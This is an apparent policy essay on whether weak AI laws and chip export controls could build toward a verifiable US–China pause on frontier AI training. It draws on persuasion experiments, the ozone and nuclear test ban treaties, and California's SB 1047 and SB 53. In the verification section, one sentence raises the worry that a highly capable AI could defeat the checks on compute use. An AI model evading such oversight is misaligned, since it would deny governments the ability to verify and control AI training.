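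**The MATCH Act** concerns chipmaking machines, which come mainly from a few companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States would first negotiate with the companies' home countries, then impose its own controls on the companies. Negotiators softened one provision, so the companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, rather than being banned from servicing them.

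On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed. The bills are now close to becoming law, but Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and Trump has to sign it. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added the remote-access provisions to AI OVERWATCH and given technical advice on MATCH, but had endorsed neither. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had removed a similar measure from the defence bill.

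The table compares these measures with the requirements of a global pause.

| What the parties must be able to do | Nearest American measure in December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Export licences and checks on foreign chip factories | Joint inspection, and any count of chips made in China |
| Find existing chips | Location checks under the Chip Security Act, if it passes; Nvidia's own tracking software | Chips already sold, and chips that never leave the United States |
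| Know who operates them | Ownership checks on customers under the November rule | A general register of buyers and data centres |
| Know what they are running | No general rule | Compulsory reports of training runs, and a way for a rival to check them |
| Respond to a breach | Refusal of further exports; the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Penalties agreed in advance, and a joint shut-off |

With all of these measures, the American government learns about other countries, but China learns nothing about American clusters, and it wouldn't accept a pause it couldn't check. Even Congress doesn't know what American companies are training. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that senators have the companies testify under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Senators could get those answers at a hearing well before anybody builds a register,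 but the answers would be out of date within months.

### Checking what chips are running, and stopping them

A pause would allow chips to answer customers' questions but not to train a forbidden model, and the same chips may be able to do both. *Article VII* of a proposed treaty from If Anyone Builds It lists several ways for inspectors to tell which they are doing. Inspectors could visit in person, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what their chips were computing, and inspectors could rerun a sample on their own machines. Matching results would be good evidence that the declaration was true, at least for that sample.

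Governments could also limit the equipment that connects chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly, while a small group of them can answer a customer's question by itself. If the connections between groups were slow, a data centre could still serve customers but would be poorly suited to large training runs.

Some compute controls could be built into chips. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* describes mechanisms that could estimate the compute used to train a model, prevent use beyond a limit without a licence, or confirm that a model had passed a test without revealing anything else about it. The Chinese government is unlikely to trust such a mechanism if Nvidia builds it, nor would the US government trust one from Huawei. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* instead proposes a checking system that could be added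 to existing data centres and used by countries that distrust each other. It is explicitly a working draft and invites corrections from engineers and arms control specialists.

Nobody has shown that this kind of checking works between hostile governments, so Alexander's estimate of one or two years to get the technology ready may be optimistic. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that it may also be very hard to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat. That is a reason to start a pause before such an AI exists.

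Joint shut-off is the furthest from any present measure. It would let each government stop a breach at once, but it would also let China switch off American data centres during a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan. As each economy came to depend more on its data centres, neither country's military leaders would want the other to be able to switch them off.

A pause may not need a shut-off. If inspectors caught China training a forbidden model, the United States could resume its own training, which is a serious threat as long as China prefers a pause to a race. The threat only works if inspectors find the breach before it produces a decisive lead. A shut-off therefore matters most when detection is slow or when a single forbidden run could do irreversible harm.

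### Whether controls on China bring an agreement closer

Wiblin thinks that stronger export controls and better enforcement would improve the American bargaining position if the United States ever wanted an AI treaty. Plan A depends on a similar advantage, because China accepts the agreement partly to turn a race it is losing into a tie. If China had as many good chips as the United States, it would have less reason to accept. Controls also keep chip production concentrated in a few factories, where inspectors can count the chips.

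The opposite argument is that a country cut off from foreign chips will make its own. Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”* mentions this fear while reporting Amodei's defence of the controls in early 2025. Domestic production would make a pause harder to verify. Washington can press TSMC to admit inspectors but can't do the same with SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so every order that moves from TSMC to SMIC makes counting chips depend more on China's consent.

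The evidence on Chinese production supports both sides. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* links to reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT wants 30% of the world market for DRAM, the most common kind of computer memory, by 2030, and is adding a sixth very large factory. The 30% share is only a target. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so Chinese factories are still buying a lot of foreign equipment. But in January China let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s. The Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, describes this as an attempt to balance the need for AI against the growth of domestic industry. China wouldn't have had to balance the two if it had enough good chips of its own.

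It is hard to tell how much of this growth the controls caused. China has been trying to build a semiconductor industry for about a decade, while the main American restrictions on AI chips date from 2022. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but China would have wanted its own industry anyway.

Smuggling is easier to document. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* reports that recent cases involve billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any the United States allows China to buy, was also found in a data centre used by China Telecom.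 In November the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

The smuggling suggests that the controls do restrict Chinese buyers, who still value American chips enough to break the law for them. It also complicates any later treaty, because Plan A relies on customer records to trace chips outside the giant data centres, and a smuggled chip has a false record. A strict ban with weak enforcement could therefore leave China with fewer chips in total but more that inspectors can't find. Someone who wants a pause has a strong reason to support adding location checks to export bans, and perhaps paying informants. The Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to California Insider's *Senate passes legislation to create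 whistleblower program to stop smuggling*.

Chip controls give China a reason to negotiate over the next year or two, while it can't easily replace the best foreign chips. By the mid-2030s it may have an independent industry, which would end this leverage. Washington must also be willing to trade the controls for an agreement. If Congress makes the ban permanent, a president can't offer to lift it without going back to Congress, whereas an 18-month ban leaves something to negotiate with. Which version of AI OVERWATCH passes therefore matters a great deal to campaigners who support it for the sake of a treaty.

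### Why the same control can serve a pause or a race

Nearly everyone who publicly defends the chip bills says they will help the United States beat China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, backed the Chip Security Act because "we must defend our advantage over China", according to Capitol Releases. Even safety organisations argue this way. The Center for AI Safety says location checks would let American companies export more chips and keep American AI dominant. Some chip mechanisms could enforce a training limit, but the Institute for Progress presents them mainly as a way to export chips faster.

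These arguments win votes that an argument for a pause wouldn't, and the equipment works the same way whatever the reason for buying it. If the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce will need people who can audit chip inventories, and manufacturers will have to build and maintain tracking systems. Fleet Intelligence, the software Nvidia will require overseas cloud companies to adopt, can report the location of processors for US government audits. An industry group that included Nvidia previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Once Nvidia is tracking chips, opponents of a pause will find it harder to argue that tracking is impossible.

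But a senator who votes for chip tracking to help America beat China has publicly committed to that goal. If she is later asked to halt American training, her opponent can quote her speeches about China. The American government was preparing to restrict compute abroad while expanding it at home, which fits this worry. Scott approved the chip bills on 3 December. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, Trump signed a law the same day to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure, including new data centres, and presented it as a way to compete with China.

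Competition with China isn't a very dependable reason for chip export controls. Phenomenal World (2025) suggests that the Trump administration relaxed them in 2025 because it had changed its mind about how to compete. Former officials from Trump's first term called the change a strategic mistake, but they shared the goal of beating China. If competition is the only reason for a control, a president can drop it after deciding that selling chips is a better way to compete.

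Amodei tries to reconcile the two purposes. In his second essay, he asks for all three bills and, in Mowshowitz's summary, argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. On this view, chip controls give American companies time to work on safety. That could work if a law required them to use the time that way. Without one, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to race each other, even with a longer lead over China.

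An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that American officials may want to monitor chips throughout their working lives, and cites the location checks as an example. If Chinese officials first encounter chip tracking as an American tool against Chinese companies, they may be more suspicious when a later president proposes it as a shared safeguard. Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking for rules that also apply in the United States. Congress could use a register of large American clusters to follow what is happening, and the register would give American negotiators something to offer in return for access to Chinese clusters.

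### Whether better algorithms make chip limits lapse

Limits on chips work because training a dangerous model takes a great many of them. As researchers find more efficient methods, the number falls. Let *C* be the compute needed today to train a model that the parties want to prevent, *T* the largest run that inspectors would permit or miss, and *g* the factor by which better algorithms cut the requirement each year. The limit stops working after

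*t* = log(*C*/*T*) / log *g*

years. If the dangerous model needs 100 times the permitted compute and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the limit lasts just over four years. If efficiency improves by half each year, it lasts about eleven. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the speed of algorithmic progress matters as much as the number of chips inspectors find.

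A pause could slow that progress, since researchers need compute to test ideas at scale. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement of Plan A, disagreed about how much. One estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a pause cut progress to a tenth of its previous speed, the limit in the first illustration would last about 42 years. Another commenter thought researchers would probably still discover and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. They wanted the law to restrict the spread of advanced AI research and, ideally, dissolve the AI companies.

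Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, though he was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared. Another objection was that secrecy wouldn't protect the agreement once the American and Chinese governments both had the efficient algorithm, because each could run it without the other knowing and counting chips would no longer help.

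Plan A tries to slow algorithmic research but lets the stock of chips grow in licensed data centres. This makes a surprise discovery more dangerous, because so much hardware would be available to run it. One participant in the discussion preferred to let research continue while heavily restricting the supply of chips, and thought that this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. It would also be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count factories more easily than they can monitor research. However, people would give up much of the useful computing that Plan A allows, and chip companies would oppose it more strongly.

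Governments can also lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Each reduction brings more machines under inspection, first the clusters of smaller companies and eventually those of universities. Alexander thinks inspectors could no longer keep track at that point.

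## Whether weak measures lead to strong ones: experiments and earlier treaties

Suppose two countries differ only in that one requires AI companies to publish their safety plans. If the ratchet effect is real, that country should adopt stricter rules sooner, and it should be possible to trace how the first law led to them, for example through an office that drafts the second bill or companies that stop objecting because they already comply. If the complacency effect is real, support for stricter rules should fall once the first law passes, as volunteers leave and legislators cite the existing law as a reason to wait.

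Both effects could be real but work at different speeds. A voter can lose interest within a week, while a new office takes years to get good at its job. An experiment that surveys people minutes after telling them about a policy is therefore more likely to detect complacency, and a history covering several decades is more likely to show weak measures growing stronger. Historians and campaigners also have more reason to write about policies that grew than about those that didn't.

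### Small requests and large requests

In a 1966 study by the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, only about 17% of Californian householders asked with no earlier request agreed to have a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawn. Among those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and it is the simplest form of the ratchet effect.

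Later experiments rarely found effects that large. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined 15 years of results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The average effect was small, and many of the studies found no effect or the opposite one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis from the following year, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half the people in an experiment agree to the large request, that correlation means about 58% of those who first heard a small request agree, compared with about 42% of the others. The effect also required the requests to benefit other people, but it did not depend on how much time passed between them.

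*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) describes several processes that may affect whether someone who has done a small favour agrees to the next request. She may start to see herself as a supporter of the cause, or feel committed to it. She may also resent the pressure and refuse, which would help explain why the results vary so much.

The opposite pattern is moral licensing, in which a good deed leaves people feeling free to behave worse afterwards. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 results from 31,242 participants. One good deed reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door experiments with prosocial requests, with a standardised difference of 0.44 (researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium). Licensing was reliable only when researchers measured bad behaviour, such as cheating,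 with a difference of 0.25.

The evidence for licensing is also weaker than it once looked. The effect size in the best-known result fell from 0.87 to 0.15 when many laboratories repeated the experiment. Ferguson and colleagues also cite a reanalysis suggesting that earlier meta-analyses overestimated the average effect because journals tend to publish positive results. According to the reanalysis, the average effect may be no different from zero.

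This modestly favors Levin's side, because asking a senator to co-sponsor a reporting bill and later to support audits is much more like a foot-in-the-door experiment than like giving someone a chance to cheat.

Pause campaigners can appeal to the reverse order, known as the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. Tyler Johnston's argument about anchoring, in his exchange with Levin, relied on a similar idea. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* puts the correlation between this technique and compliance at 0.15, but the technique worked only when the second request came soon after the first. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) later found a correlation of 0.126 across 78 results on whether people said yes. Across 39 results on whether people did what the researchers asked, the correlation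 was only 0.052, which was not statistically significant.

So a senator who turns down a treaty in March probably won't feel obliged to vote for an audit bill in October, even if she speaks well of it. The technique is also designed to win the smaller request, so it gives no reason to expect that anyone will eventually agree to the larger one.

### When people can choose a milder policy

Six American experiments published in 2019 came closer to the dispute about AI, because participants had to decide on policies. The researchers asked them to imagine being policymakers and consider a carbon tax of $40 a ton. They also described a "nudge" (a mild measure that steers people without forcing them) that would put households on a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

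Later experiments varied the order of the questions, and some replaced the climate policies with an expansion of social security and a nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan. In the table, "not significant" means a difference of that size could fairly easily arise by chance.

| Participants | Comparison | Support for the stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | Carbon tax alone, then with the green nudge also available | 70% fell to 55% |
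| 800 adults | The same, with the tax described mildly | 72% fell to 63% (not significant) |
| The same 800 | The same, with the tax described as costly | 46% fell to 38% (not significant) |
| 802 adults | Costly tax alone, then with the green nudge also available | 45% fell to 26% |
| The same 802 | Costly tax alone, then with an unrelated pension nudge | 44% in both cases |
| 1,208 adults | Tax question first, then nudge question first | 61% fell to 43% |
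| The same 1,208 | Social security expansion first, then pension nudge first | 59% fell to 41% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | Tax question first, then nudge question first | 76% fell to 59% |
| The same 641 | Social security expansion first, then pension nudge first | 64% fell to 54% (not significant) |
| 757 adults | Tax question first, then nudge question first | 70% fell to 60% (not significant) |

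The researchers assigned participants at random in each row that compares two groups. Nearly every difference is in the same direction, and the combined effect across the climate experiments was 0.30. Many participants gave up the tax even though they could have had both policies. The pension nudge didn't change support for the carbon tax, so participants weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have treated the green nudge as a cheaper way to address the same problem. They usually rated it at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would have cut emissions far more.

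The last experiment also tested two ways to remove the effect. When the researchers explained that the green nudge would make only a small difference to total emissions, support for the tax was 72%, slightly higher than when people considered the tax first. Support was 73% when the researchers explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither explanation significantly changed support for the nudge, which stayed at around 80%.

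This supports Soares' advice about candour. An advocate who tells a legislator that an audit bill would remove only a small part of the danger may prevent complacency without losing the bill. Asking about the strong policy first didn't reduce support for the weak one either. But no participant had to worry about looking unreasonable to colleagues, and Levin thinks ambitious requests do harm through that worry.

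People may also lose interest in government action after doing something themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a campaign in Japan encouraged households to save electricity. Seth Werfel, a political scientist at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist to mark what they had done to save electricity. According to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017), the people with checklists were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax. Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most.

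Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* adds that the survey was done about four years after the campaign. Everyone in Japan had lived through the same campaign by then, so the experiment measured the effect of being reminded of it. A checklist with one very easy action had no significant effect, so people apparently need to feel they have done a fair amount for the effect to appear.

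Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, looked for the limits of this effect among residents of the eastern and midwestern United States. In their first study, which analysed 3,182 people, filling in a checklist of energy-saving habits lowered support for a carbon tax by 0.16 standard deviations when the researchers described the tax as a cost to individuals. The checklist made no significant difference when they described the tax as a charge on industry. Describing the tax as a charge on industry rather than individuals also raised support for it by 0.98 standard deviations, about six times the checklist effect.

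In a second study of 1,599 people, the checklist alone no longer had a significant effect, even though the tax was again a cost to individuals. Among participants who also wrote about how their habits reflected their values and identity, 57% supported the tax, compared with just under 50% of people who had no checklist. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021), a review of the evidence, similarly advises presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal.

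Other results are mixed. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that a message about individual action lowered support for climate policy among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. *From plastic bottle recycling to policy support* (2016), an experiment with 283 American students, found signs that recycling a bottle reduced Democrats' support for a campus environmental fund. But Ferguson and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment as evidence that recycling increased support. An analysis combining 38 studies of environmental behaviour, with 26,613 participants, found strong evidence that one action had no effect on other actions, and weak evidence that it had no effect on intentions.

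For AI, the finding about who bears the burden matters most. A law on safety plans or audits requires almost nothing from voters, so few can feel they have already done their share. A halt would also seem to fall on industry, at least until people noticed it was delaying products they wanted. The risk that personal sacrifice will make people complacent therefore seems small. A more serious risk, seen in the nudge experiments, is that people will believe a mild rule has dealt with the problem.

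Promises by companies can create the same impression. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes. They first asked participants about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described companies that had agreed to use 30% or 70% recycled plastic, with either half or all of the industry taking part, and asked about the strict rules again (Malhotra, 2019).

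Fairly modest programmes reduced the demand for strict rules in all three groups, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company joined a weak programme, and 4% when every company joined a strong one. In a working paper a year earlier, Malhotra and colleagues had reported that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies took part.

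That condition is hard to meet in an industry with thousands of companies but easy in frontier AI, where only a few companies need to sign a joint pledge. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of activism and regulation, suggests that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. If an advocate thinks only two years are left, the delay could matter much more than the savings.

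### From survey answers to votes

People with political experience showed these effects too. More than half of the public policy graduates had held a job in which they influenced policy, and support for both strong policies fell significantly among them when the mild one came first. Government officials in Malhotra's experiments responded to voluntary programmes much as voters did.

Participants in the experiments can adopt a carbon tax by ticking a box, whereas a member of Congress has to find a majority for it, and often the strong policy isn't on offer at all. If a halt has almost no chance this year, a transparency law can't take much support away from it this year. The experiments are more informative when both options are realistic, such as in a session where an audit bill and a superintelligence ban come up together. Leaders could then use the audit bill as an excuse not to schedule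 a vote on the ban.

The foot-in-the-door effect is also hard to apply to Congress, because it depends on a person remembering what she did and wanting to be consistent. Congress as a whole has no self-image, and elections replace some of its members every two years. An individual senator does have a voting record that journalists and opponents remember, so consistency probably matters more to her than to a householder with a sign on the lawn, but no experiment described here tested this.

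The larger omission is that these experiments capture only a law's effect on opinion. No participant gained a job or a subsidy from the nudge, and no company had to invest in complying with it. Testing whether laws create a ratchet by changing what people can do, or what they stand to gain, requires evidence from actual policies.

### Policies that build their own support

Climate policy researchers have studied this as policy sequencing, which means choosing early measures that make stricter ones possible later. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments should begin by supporting clean energy industries, because those industries will then help push for carbon pricing. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that starting is difficult because climate policy threatens powerful companies from the beginning, while no strong interest group benefits from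 it at first. The first measures should therefore create such groups or win over existing ones.

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, turned this into a more general model, with examples from Germany and California. They first identify what prevents a stricter policy now, such as high costs or hostile interests, and then look for an earlier measure that would remove that barrier. They include a measure in the sequence only if it makes the next one easier.

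German support for renewable power shows how weak measures can lead to strong ones even if voters don't become more worried about the climate. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed a fixed price, usually for 20 years, to people who fed wind or solar electricity into the grid. This gave farmers, homeowners and manufacturers income to defend. German demand also helped make solar panels cheaper, which reduced the cost of later limits on emissions in Germany and other countries.

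The first step can also create opponents, for instance if electricity bills rise too quickly. *Starting low, reaching high?*, by Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, examined how European Union climate and energy policies became stricter, and concluded that it can help to control costs, compensate reluctant participants, encourage learning and move decisions to the European level. The first measure may also need a second one to be effective. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, recommended linking the closure of some German coal plants to higher carbon prices in the following decade, so that the closures would have a lasting effect on total emissions.

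Most small AI laws do badly by this standard. Requiring a company to publish its safety plan costs it little, but creates no industry that would profit from a stricter law. An audit law does better because it creates work for auditors. However, a solar manufacturer can expect to sell more panels each time climate policy tightens, whereas an AI auditor needs companies to keep training models that require audits. Auditors might lobby hard for stricter audits but oppose a halt, which would eliminate much of their work.

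Companies that make tracking and inspection equipment are more promising allies, because a halt would need their products. Location checks also reduce the cost of a later agreement, just as German demand reduced the cost of solar power. Measures that make a halt more feasible should therefore come before transparency laws, even though transparency laws are usually the easiest to pass.

### Ozone, 1985 to 1990

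Chemists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. International talks went more slowly. The United States and several allies wanted other countries to restrict spray cans too, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity, which would have required little of its own producers for years.

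The result was the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which governments promised to cooperate on research and share information but not to cut anything. Such a weak agreement could have worried someone who feared complacency, but the delegates also asked the United Nations Environment Programme to organise negotiations on CFCs, with the aim of finishing a protocol in 1987.

They met that deadline. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to stop increasing their use of halons, a related group of chemicals. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later in Copenhagen, they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

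Several parts of the protocol made it easier to tighten. Its members had to review the limits at least every four years, using advice from panels of experts. For chemicals already on the list, they could agree on deeper cuts by a two-thirds majority that also represented enough of the world's consumption. Those cuts bound every member without further ratification. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

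Commercial interests changed as well. In March 1988, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, then announced that it would stop making them. A company that has invested in substitutes has reason to want a complete ban, since cheap CFCs would otherwise undercut its products. The London meeting also created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within about two years.

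Researchers later found similar methods in European climate policy. The first treaty provided a forum and a date, but it didn't cut emissions or make anyone rich. Most of the self-reinforcing parts were in the second treaty, which already contained binding cuts.

### Nuclear testing since 1963

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground test might look like an earthquake. The Soviet government offered two or three inspections a year on its territory, but the Americans wanted at least seven. In August 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal.

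The treaty stopped the three countries from spreading radioactive fallout through open-air tests, and in its preamble they promised further negotiations to end all testing. But President Kennedy had to win over the military and the Senate, so he promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States carried out roughly two thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after signing. France and China didn't join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

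The weaker Partial Test Ban Treaty passed in a few months in 1963, but negotiators didn't finish the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996. More than 60 years after the partial ban, the comprehensive one still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several have not. The US Senate voted against it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The historian Paul Boyer gives some support to the complacency explanation. His *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how quickly American protest against nuclear weapons faded after 1963, and cites polls in which the share of Americans naming nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1964. One of his explanations was that the test ban treaty created an illusion of diminished risk. Mushroom clouds and fallout in children's milk disappeared from the news, although the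 arsenals continued to grow.

Boyer also gave other explanations, including the Vietnam War, which drew many activists' attention, and growing confidence in nuclear deterrence. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the worldwide disarmament movement, also lists the treaty alongside Vietnam and exhaustion. The polls can't separate these causes. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the calmer relations that followed also fell between the two dates, so public fear might well have declined without a treaty.

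It is also unclear whether a comprehensive ban was achievable in 1963. The negotiators had already failed to agree on inspections, so without the partial treaty, tests in the atmosphere and the protests may have continued. The protests might have forced a compromise on inspections within a few years, but the historical evidence doesn't show that they would have. It does show that the partial treaty removed the harm that had mobilised people.

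A group of non-nuclear countries later tried to turn the 1963 treaty into a comprehensive ban through an amendment conference in January 1991, which the treaty's rules allowed them to call. An amendment needed the consent of all three original members, and the United States, one of the three, refused. Under the Montreal Protocol's rules for deeper cuts, a single country could not have blocked the change.

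### Did the first step cause the second?

Strong rules to protect the ozone layer followed weak ones, which looks like a success for small steps. But growing public alarm may have led governments to adopt both, in which case the weak rules did not help bring about the strong ones.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the pattern can be. Suppose half of a group of countries are very worried about some danger and half are not. Of the worried countries, 80% pass a weak law and 40% a strong one. Of the others, 20% pass a weak law and 5% a strong one. Suppose also that within each half, passing the weak law doesn't change a country's chance of passing the strong one. Then 33% of the countries with a weak law will also have a strong one, compared with 12% of those without, so the weak law appears to nearly triple the chance of a strong one even though it has no effect.

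Common causes can also hide a ratchet, where weak laws lead to stronger ones. If opponents allow weak laws mainly where pressure for strong ones is about to succeed, countries with weak laws may later look stuck even though the laws helped a little. Researchers therefore need to compare places with similar levels of concern, or find places that passed the weak law for an accidental reason. They can't do this properly with the ozone layer or the Cold War, because each is a single case.

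The alternative is to look for evidence of how the first measure affected the second. The obvious rival explanation for the Montreal Protocol is the Antarctic ozone hole, whose discovery British scientists published in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention. However, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played no part in the negotiations themselves, because scientists had not yet established what caused it. The discovery may still have made politicians and the public more willing to accept an agreement.

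Vienna set up the talks that produced the protocol, but it is hard to measure how much this helped. Without it, governments might have taken longer to organise talks, or they might have managed just as well, since several already wanted binding cuts in 1985. The case for a ratchet is stronger between Montreal and London, because governments tightened an existing schedule under rules they had written for that purpose. Even there, the timing of the new scientific findings and DuPont's decision helped.

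Governments copied the legal form of the ozone treaties when they negotiated on climate. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 also began without binding cuts, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added them for industrial countries. The United States never ratified Kyoto, Canada withdrew from it, and global emissions continued to rise. So a general treaty followed by a protocol isn't enough to make weak measures lead to effective ones. Replacing fossil fuels was also much more expensive than replacing CFCs, and the companies that sold fossil fuels had more to lose.

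For the same reason, a list of weak AI laws that later became stricter would prove little by itself. Concern about AI rose quickly between 2023 and 2026, so weak and strict laws would both have become more likely anyway. It is more useful to ask whether, in writing the stricter law, legislators used something the weaker one had changed.

### Features that separate the two outcomes

The ozone agreements kept the problem visible. The Vienna Convention removed no CFCs and encouraged more measurement, so governments continued to receive bad news. The partial test ban removed the part of the problem that people could see and left most of the military competition in place. An AI law also risks weakening public pressure for stronger measures if it deals with the harms that annoy voters most, such as deepfakes or data centres that raise electricity bills, but leaves frontier training alone. Incident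 reporting carries less of this risk because it gives people more to worry about, provided that someone publishes the reports.

Who would benefit from the next step also matters. DuPont could sell substitutes after a ban, and German solar companies could sell more panels. Weapons laboratories had no comparable reason to want an end to underground testing. In frontier AI, the most influential companies earn their money from the activity that a pause would stop. Campaigners can't count on these companies to change sides as DuPont did, unless the companies find a safer product that sells just as well.

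The Montreal Protocol shows the value of a scheduled review in which a majority can tighten the rules. A bill can do something similar by setting a date for a review, naming who will conduct it and letting a regulator lower a threshold without returning to Congress. A promise in the preamble, like the one in the test ban treaty, gives future campaigners something to quote but doesn't oblige anyone to act.

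Some weak measures settle a technical question that a strong one depends on. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left such a question open. Its negotiators disagreed about inspections, so they banned only the tests they could already detect, and they faced the same disagreement when they returned to underground tests. A pause raises a similar problem, because governments can count chips more easily than they can check what the chips are computing. A law that funds verification research addresses that problem, but a law that regulates only what companies already disclose does not.

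Finally, supporters should look at what they gave away to get the measure passed. Kennedy won support for his treaty by promising more of the tests it didn't ban. Supporters would be making the same kind of trade if they won the last votes for a federal audit bill by stopping states from passing stricter laws, or got a chip bill passed by promising to build more data centres at home.

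## What the first AI safety laws and pledges led to

AI law is too young to have a history like that of the ozone treaties, but by December 2026 several early laws, bills and company promises had successors. The questions for each are whether the successor was stricter, whether it built on the earlier measure, and whether anybody used the earlier measure as a reason to go no further. Each measure would borrow from the last and exceed it if only the ratchet effect were at work, whereas opponents would keep citing the early laws against the later ones if only complacency were.

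### California passes the weaker bill

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely and to undergo a yearly outside audit. According to LegiPlex's summary, it would also have let the attorney general sue developers and created a Board of Frontier Models. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He made this complacency argument against a strong bill when California had no weaker law in place.

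Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. An early California Assembly analysis called the new bill narrower than SB 1047, though it still included annual outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill. According to a later Assembly analysis, they also made other concessions, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

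Wiener's second bill was weaker than his first, and he built it from what remained of the first. The simplest explanation for its passage seems to be that he wrote a bill the governor would sign, and he also had Anthropic's support for it. Someone who believes in opening with a large demand could still claim it as a success, because a modest law followed a rejected ambitious one within a year. But in the door-in-the-face experiments, the effect depended on a short gap between the two requests.

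The table compares California's two bills with New York's law and two federal proposals.

| Measure | Who has the main duties | Outside audits | Largest fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Every year | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for a repeat | Vetoed in 2024 |
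| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in revenue | None | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026, with some provisions from 2027 |
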